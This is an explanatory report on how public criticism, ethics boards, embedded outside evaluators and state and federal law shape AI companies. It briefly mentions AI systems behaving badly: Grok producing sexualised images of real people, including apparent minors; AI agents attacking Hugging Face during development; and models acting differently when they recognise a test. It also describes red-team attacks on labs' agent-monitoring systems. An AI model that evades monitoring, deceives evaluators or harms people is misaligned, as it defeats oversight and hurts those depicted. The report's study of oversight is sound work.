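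The moratoria did not deprive American police of facial recognition, because they could still buy it from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, which had made no such promises. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches on its system. Clearview was already selling to police before June 2020, so the figure doesn't show how many customers came from Amazon or Microsoft. Like Hanwha, a specialist is also harder to shame, because it would have to give up its main business.

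### Grok's images, day by day

Critics don't always need a careful measurement. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so anyone could see the fault. The response came in stages over the next two weeks:

- 2 January 2026: Reuters reports that Grok is flooding X with sexualised images of women and minors. A post from Grok's own account admits to gaps in its safeguards. India's technology ministry gives X 72 hours to act.
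- 5 January: Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January.
- 8 January: The European Commission orders X to preserve its documents about Grok.
- 9 January: X restricts image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Non-subscribers can still use the separate Grok app.
- 10 and 11 January: Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok.
- 12 January: Ofcom opens a formal investigation.
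- 14 January: California's attorney general opens another. X announces that it has stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

While the company faced mainly press criticism, it issued a statement and warned users against making illegal content. It restricted the product only once regulators were involved, and the restriction on all users came after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. This sequence doesn't by itself show that regulators were more effective than the press, because they were reacting to the same reports. Without the coverage, Ofcom might not have written to X that week.

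The details of the final announcement are better evidence than the dates. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or bikinis in places where such images are illegal. That part of the change, at least, was a response to the law, because a company acting mainly to protect its reputation would have had little reason to distinguish between countries.

The best-known count of the images came out after X had announced its restrictions, so it could not have prompted them. On 22 January the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. As with IBM's claims about its own software, outside tests were needed to show whether the restrictions worked. In tests that Reuters published on 3 February, its reporters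 uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues, and Grok still produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests.

### Grading the laboratories

Safety scorecards try to apply the method of *Gender Shades* to whole companies. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. A panel of outside experts gives each frontier developer a letter grade, using evidence the institute gathered from published documents and a questionnaire.

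Grades mostly rose over the first three editions, in December 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. OpenAI went from D+ to C and then C+, and Google DeepMind from D+ to C− and then C. Anthropic rose from C to C+ and stayed there. Meta got an F in the first edition and grades in the D range afterwards.

It is much less clear that the companies became safer, or that the index caused any improvement. The institute used 42 indicators in the first edition and 33 in the second, and the panel's membership changed, so some of the change in grades may come from differences in marking. A company can also improve its grade by publishing a document or answering the questionnaire more fully. Such disclosure may be useful, but it is a change at the level of policy and reveals little to outsiders about how the company trains its models. In the second edition, OpenAI got credit for being the only company to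 have published its full whistleblowing policy. It more likely published the policy because of the 2024 revelations about its exit agreements than because of a poor grade. Between the first two editions, Meta published a frontier safety framework, its policy tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities, but it had already promised governments that it would.

Companies object that the index misses work they do in private. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the grades did not take all its safety efforts into account. Others may distrust the institute because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and so might grade the companies developing it harshly. The institute replies that independent experts set the grades, though it chooses the experts and the questions.

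The index's lowest marks are for plans to control AI that is smarter than people. No company got better than a D for this in either of the 2025 editions. Microsoft could reduce a classifier's error rate by retraining it on more varied faces, but nobody at a frontier laboratory knows how to earn an A for controlling smarter-than-human AI. A company that took its low mark seriously might have to stop trying to build such AI.

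### Boycotts and share prices

Research on older industries helps explain why press coverage matters so much. Brayden King's 2008 study, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined boycotts of American companies, using national newspaper reports from 1990 to 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already been declining.

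King and Sarah Soule had studied investors' reactions the year before, in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs*. For several hundred protests against American companies from 1962 to 1990, they compared the company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movement. On average the price fell by about one percent or less. Protests did more harm when they concerned workers or consumers and when newspapers gave them more space. They did less harm to companies that the press had already covered heavily, presumably because investors knew those companies well and learned little from the protest.

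A one percent fall in a very large company's share price is still a lot of money, but the price may recover, and managers know that. Both studies also leave out protests that newspapers ignored, so they may overstate the usual effect. The findings are therefore a reason to be cautious about expecting ordinary protests to influence the largest AI developers, which the press writes about every day. In the Grok case, criticism could not lower a share price because neither X nor xAI was listed on a stock exchange in January 2026.

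## What do private dialogue, ethics boards and outside evaluators achieve?

Outsiders usually have to deal with a company directly to learn how it trains an unreleased model or plans a new weapon, or to change a decision before it becomes public. They can see much less of this work than of a released product such as Grok, whose output was visible to anyone on X in January 2026.

Someone who writes privately to a company with a request learns only what the company chooses to tell them. If it refuses, they can publish the refusal, organise a boycott or give up. Members of a standing advisory board hear about products before the public does, but the company can overrule them. They can then stay or resign. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to unreleased models, data or staff. The evaluator can therefore check the company's claims against its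 own records. If the company rejects the findings, the evaluator can publish as much as the contract allows.

### Letters to the makers of landmine parts

In the 1990s Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had helped make antipersonnel landmines, many of them by supplying components. It asked the companies to renounce any future part in making mines. By April 1997, when it published its report *Exposing the Source*, 17 had agreed, including Motorola. General Electric, Raytheon and Alliant Techsystems were among those that had not.

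The companies could expect publicity whatever they replied. Human Rights Watch wanted to stigmatise the producers, and its report named both those that agreed and those that refused. The prospect of publicity probably helped, as the threat of a boycott did with KAIST, which had given Toby Walsh no assurances when he asked privately. But nobody made the same request without that prospect, so we can't tell how many of the 17 would have agreed anyway.

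How much business a company stood to lose also mattered. A maker of electronic parts with thousands of other customers could easily give up mine work, but munitions were Alliant's main business. Companies also had little future mine work to give up, because the United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and produced its last ones in 1997. So although the campaign won 17 written policies, it probably prevented few mines from being made.

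### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature.

The board later spent about a year considering whether police should test a drone armed with a Taser. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against even a limited trial. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The board had never reviewed that plan, and it objected publicly the same day. Within four days nine members had resigned and Smith had paused the project.

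The board's private vote did not stop Smith, so its influence in June came from making the disagreement public. The resignations coincided with wide criticism of the idea of armed drones in schools, and either alone might have made him pause.

Axon did not promise to abandon the project. It replaced the board with a new advisory council, and in 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones that police fly indoors. By the end of 2025 it had not put an armed version on sale. The board's earlier success was less durable. Axon followed its advice on face recognition for about six years, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

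### Google's council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as face recognition. The council was to meet four times that year. It would have heard whatever cases Google brought to it, and it had no power to block anything.

More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

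We can't tell from this case whether Google would have taken the council's advice. The case does show that a board has little protection when a company can create and dissolve it by announcement. Employees had no formal role in choosing the members, but they influenced the outcome more than the members did.

### The promise of "employee-like access"

Outside evaluators have traditionally examined models shortly before release. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why this is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model and responds to warning signs, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. And a model may behave differently when it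 recognises a test. The agents' attack on Hugging Face happened during development, so testing the finished model could not have prevented it.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both compared the evaluators' access to an employee's, which is vague because employees' access varies. A salesperson at OpenAI, for example, presumably sees very little of a training run.

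Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation groups tried to make the idea precise. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five requirements:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
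- Evaluators can publish their findings and speak freely to the developer's board. The developer may ask only for time-limited redactions to protect such things as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who assess comparable risks, and can talk to staff one to one.

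The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage, who had resigned from Axon's board in 2022. They also included the head of Transluce, a non-profit that OpenAI later chose as an evaluator. Evaluators have an interest in demanding generous access, but they also know best what they need to see.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's first agreement under the new promise fits the conditions poorly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm would each invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic would pay Accenture despite admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude, under a partnership announced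 in December 2025. That looks like the kind of other business the Forum's signatories wanted to rule out.

The agreement with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced it on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The evaluators may not see customer data or legally privileged material. They also generally may not see the models' architecture, which Anthropic fears could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

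Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can complain publicly about a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms were apparently hard to get. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. METR had published a list of desirable terms the day before the announcement. Publicity may have helped METR too, though Anthropic might have given way in private.

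Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. METR is the only one in the highest tier and has more rights than the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access later.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and plans to test its monitoring system. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

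| | Models | Code and records | Staff | Internal messages | Control of publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's minimum | As for senior risk staff | As for senior risk staff | One-to-one talks | As for senior risk staff | Evaluator's, with narrow, time-limited redactions | No period set |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly as for risk staff | Roughly as for risk staff, generally without architecture | Staff encouraged to share | Internal tools roughly as for risk staff | METR's, with narrow redactions | Began October 2026 |
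| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased | Relevant code, data and training records | Those OpenAI approves | No Slack | Apollo's, with redactions | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions saved during one training run | Samples of outputs and monitoring records | As agreed with OpenAI | No Slack | METR's, with redactions | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful, at least one internal-only | Selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Those OpenAI approves, according to Mother Jones | No Slack | Transluce's, with redactions and no results on internal-only models | Six weeks |
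| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internals of models in training | "Deep access", undefined | Works with OpenAI's researchers | No Slack | Will publish some findings | Not specified |

The terms differ most from an employee's in access to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it hard for a worried engineer to speak in confidence.

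Apollo also can't freely publish what employees tell it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. If an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor during a training run, for example, Apollo may report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

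The assessments are also narrow in scope. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, noticed a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. He also noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord it had signed but did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

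Some of the sharpest criticism came from former employees. OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The programme does have strengths. OpenAI chose several organisations with different expertise, as the Forum's signatories wanted. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and can take disputes directly to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce also plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

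Developers also have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems earlier in the year, but it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

The lack of standards is a weaker defence. Anthropic made much the same point in September, yet a month later it gave METR far broader access, on terms OpenAI could have copied. A fairer defence is that this is a pilot, which should be judged by whether the second phase is broader. The early signs are mixed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching any definite conclusion.

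### What the evaluators have delivered

Much of the useful work began before the September promises. In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies then approved the non-public details it could include. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI and reported similar success in October.

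Evaluators have also criticised a developer publicly while working with it. In the spring METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI automating its research was low, and wrote in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

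Dialogue has changed some documents. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public report to include similar changes. The revision doesn't show that Anthropic trained or released the model differently.

METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting, on 20 October and 5 November. The embedded team is unlikely to be solely responsible for them, since the earlier review appeared five days after Anthropic announced the team's access. OpenAI's agreements had produced no public reports by early December, and Transluce was not due to start until then. The leaders of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also endorsed embedded evaluation in September, but they did so on social media, which commits them to much less than a contract would.

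### Access without a say

None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or delay a release. The evaluator supplies information, and the developer decides how to use it. This works well when the developer wants the information. A company will usually want to close a hole in its monitoring system, because the repair is cheap and the hole could lead to another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. But if an evaluator concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to use, the company has a strong reason to disagree, and the evaluator's influence then depends on who else learns of the conclusion.

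Control of publication therefore matters as much as access. Human Rights Watch could name the companies that refused its request because it had no obligations to them. Evaluators give up some of that freedom in order to see more. This may be worthwhile, since an outsider with no access might have nothing to publish, but the evaluator must be able to keep working without the developer's goodwill. METR is in a fairly strong position because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator that depends on one laboratory for its income or access would find it much harder to publish an unwelcome result.

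The developer gains credibility as soon as it announces a partnership with outside evaluators, months before they have found anything. Readers who see METR, SecureBio and Accenture listed together may assume that all three can publish as freely as METR. They may also mistake a short visit for a thorough inspection. According to Mother Jones, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

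Evaluators' right to describe their own restrictions offers some protection against this. Apollo and Transluce both have it, and Transluce has promised to list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But describing a restriction doesn't tell the public what the evaluator found. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, and Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it discovers something similar this winter, it can tell OpenAI's executives and the board's safety committee, who will decide whether to tell the public.

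## How does public pressure become law, and what weakens it on the way?

A law could require OpenAI to disclose what Transluce finds out about its internal models, whatever the two have agreed between themselves.

Getting a law passed usually takes longer than getting a promise from a company. Campaigners first have to persuade politicians that a danger is real. Officials or legislators then draft a rule, and the companies it would bind get several chances to lobby to weaken or stop it before it takes effect. Any rule that survives applies to every company in its scope, including those that ignored the campaigners' original appeal.

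### From the letters to Bletchley Park

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the British government announced a global summit on AI safety. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the experts' warning of the previous week. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already responded to the statement, as STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. That October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the statement's one sentence and argued that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers" were warning of such risks. Although signing the statement didn't commit the executives to anything, Sunak could cite their signatures as a reason for government to intervene.

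Much of the British effort began before the extinction statement. In April the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on large AI models. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* presented the taskforce mainly as a way to increase Britain's own capability. In May the G7 leaders discussed AI in Hiroshima, and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Extinction was apparently already a topic, since readers were commenting on a forum post called *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023) five days before the statement came out. The pause letter of March may have influenced some of this. The extinction statement probably affected how the government described the summit more than whether it held one.

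The taskforce changed more visibly. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly criticised the race to build "God-like AI", to chair it. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and at the summit in November it became the AI Safety Institute. IET reported that Hogarth would stay as chair and that Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 letters, would lead the institute's first report. The United States announced its own institute at the same event.

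Sunak wanted the institute because developers were "marking their own homework". But he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they didn't yet fully understand. So the institute could test models that companies chose to share, but it couldn't order a company to do anything. Both institutes outlasted the governments that founded them, but both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

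Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, told Axios that the voluntary promises companies had made to the White House were "not nearly up to the task", and he hoped for American legislation in 2024. Congress passed none that year, but California's legislature did.

### California's first bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill and helped to write it. This is the most direct link between the 2023 letters and a specific piece of legislation.

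OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the matter instead. Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Supporters included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies.

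Anthropic asked for amendments, and in August Wiener made many of them. He removed a proposed state agency, criminal penalties for lying to it, and the attorney general's power to sue over careless safety practices before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He then asked for advice from a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener used it in drafting a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

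| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in cost | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | Not required |
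| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Safety plan | Required and published, with redactions allowed | Required and published, with redactions allowed |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but fewer employees qualify |

The provisions most likely to delay a release or cost developers money disappeared. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish the kind of plans that several already published voluntarily. An earlier version included audits, but legislators removed them shortly before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed European or federal arrangements instead. Meta called the finished law a positive step.

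How much of this weakening the companies caused is unclear, because Newsom had given his own reason for the veto. But SB 53 still selects models by size, which he had criticised, and leaves out the duties that the companies had criticised. He may have thought that making the wrong developers publish documents would do less damage than banning the wrong models. Even so, the comparison suggests that the duties mattered more to the outcome than the size threshold did.

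### Copies in other states

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, including a ban on releasing dangerous models much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois legislators also took up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

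Utah's HB 286 used California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, wanted large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent and plans to bring the bill back.

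xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and legislators replaced the law before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

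### The campaign to override the states

If Congress passes a federal law that pre-empts state laws, it overrides them. A company that has lost in Sacramento or Albany can still win in Washington this way, and a federal law that overrode state rules without replacing them would leave it with no rules at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes several attempts:

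- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump orders the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and denies some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- 23 July 2026: Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

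Seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft with a three-year freeze on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against such a freeze.

Companies have a reasonable case for a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a panel in December 2026 that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. He also argued that small companies might leave states where compliance costs too much (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption,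 which CCIA's economist assumes.

Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress could set a common standard by matching the strongest state protections. Schruers' examples also concern consumer websites more than frontier safety, where the main state laws are already similar.

Butler argues, perhaps rightly, that a president has no power to cancel state laws, but the administration has had some success without cancelling any. Utah's bill failed after a letter, and Colorado rewrote its law during a lawsuit. A state legislature that expects a long fight with Washington may give in early, as the retailer Lowe's did with the Rainforest Action Network.

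### Election money

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The industry has since put far more into elections, through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI's investors, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which supports stricter rules, followed a few months later. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results of the November 2026 elections, with two of Leading the Future's races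 still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores' race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | At least 41 | 10 |

Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The side that spent less won, so money alone can't explain his defeat. The overall success rates are even weaker evidence of money's influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

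The race also affected the donors. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a promise of another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

By then, ties to the AI industry had become a liability for candidates. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear those voters more than the industry's money. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he publicly backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Wiener won a seat in the US House with Public First's help.

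### What Congress is considering

The Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans to pass one. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Leading the Future therefore has to persuade far fewer legislators to block a bill than its opponents do to pass one. Democrats also disagree among themselves about who should write the rules, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

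The FRONTIER Act, the most developed proposal, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI backed it in September (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026).

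On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline of a revised version. It would make federal law a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would survive, and would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The timing suggests the election helped, either because Trahan took notice of the voters or because she no longer needed a Republican partner to get a bill through the House.

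Amodei's proposals of 30 November go further, but they are principles rather than a bill. He wants the government to be able to block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model, under a defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary decisions (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This would restore, in a stronger form, the kind of power that California gave up. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Casar replied to Amodei that blog posts are nice but laws are better (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)).

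### Do the companies want to be regulated?

Companies that support a law may have accepted that someone should oversee them, or they may expect a law anyway and want to shape it. Looking at what a company would gain and lose under the rule it supports helps to tell these motives apart.

OpenAI's record fits the second reading better. It opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted federal rules, then backed a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that as introduced would have stopped states from adding duties. Meanwhile, its president paid for a campaign against stricter regulation. But the act would require audits, which California's SB 53 does not, so OpenAI did support a tougher law than California's.

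Anthropic has also asked for provisions that would cost it money. In passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei says federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted a rule it could easily meet would be unlikely to ask for either. Sceptics can reply that Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a waiting period for new models, so a law requiring them would cost its rivals more. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes him as asking the government to impose his own rules on the whole industry.

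In 2024, when SB 1047 was close to passing, Anthropic asked California to drop pre-harm enforcement from the bill. It now wants the federal government to be able to block models in advance. Amodei may have changed his mind because the models are far more dangerous now, but the company also risks little by asking for a strict law that the president is likely to veto.

thezvi has a more practical worry, which is that a company can satisfy a reporting law without changing much. Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own, and he expects that less willing companies could easily produce paperwork that means little.

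Trahan's revision may be a better test of both companies than their statements are. If OpenAI still supports the FRONTIER Act once the bill no longer blocks stricter state laws, the argument that the company mainly wanted pre-emption will look much weaker. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

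## What has binding regulation changed in how AI and robots are built and released?

Trahan's bill may never pass, but AI developers and robot makers are already subject to several binding rules. These differ mostly in how early in a product's life they apply.

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report information, such as its plan for handling dangerous models, but does not restrict what it builds. A required risk control obliges the company to look for a danger and reduce it. Some companies, such as robotaxi operators in California, also need a permit, and an official can halt their operations within a day by withdrawing it. Penalties and lawsuits come only after something has gone wrong, but fear of them may make a company more careful beforehand.

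| Design | Example | Stage it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | California's SB 53 | Mostly release, with some reporting on internal use |
| Required risk control | The EU AI Act's rules for the most advanced models | Release in the EU, and perhaps development |
| Permit | California's permits for driverless cars | Tests on public roads and paid service |
| Penalty or lawsuit | California's suit against OpenAI | Any stage, but only afterwards |

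### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day, so the order had much the same effect as withdrawing a permit, although ChatGPT had never needed one. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did nothing to keep out children under 13, whom its terms excluded.

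In April the authority listed what OpenAI had to do to resume. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had:

- published a notice explaining what personal data it used for training,
- given Europeans a form for objecting to that use,
- let people ask it to delete false statements about them, since it said it could not correct them,
- asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

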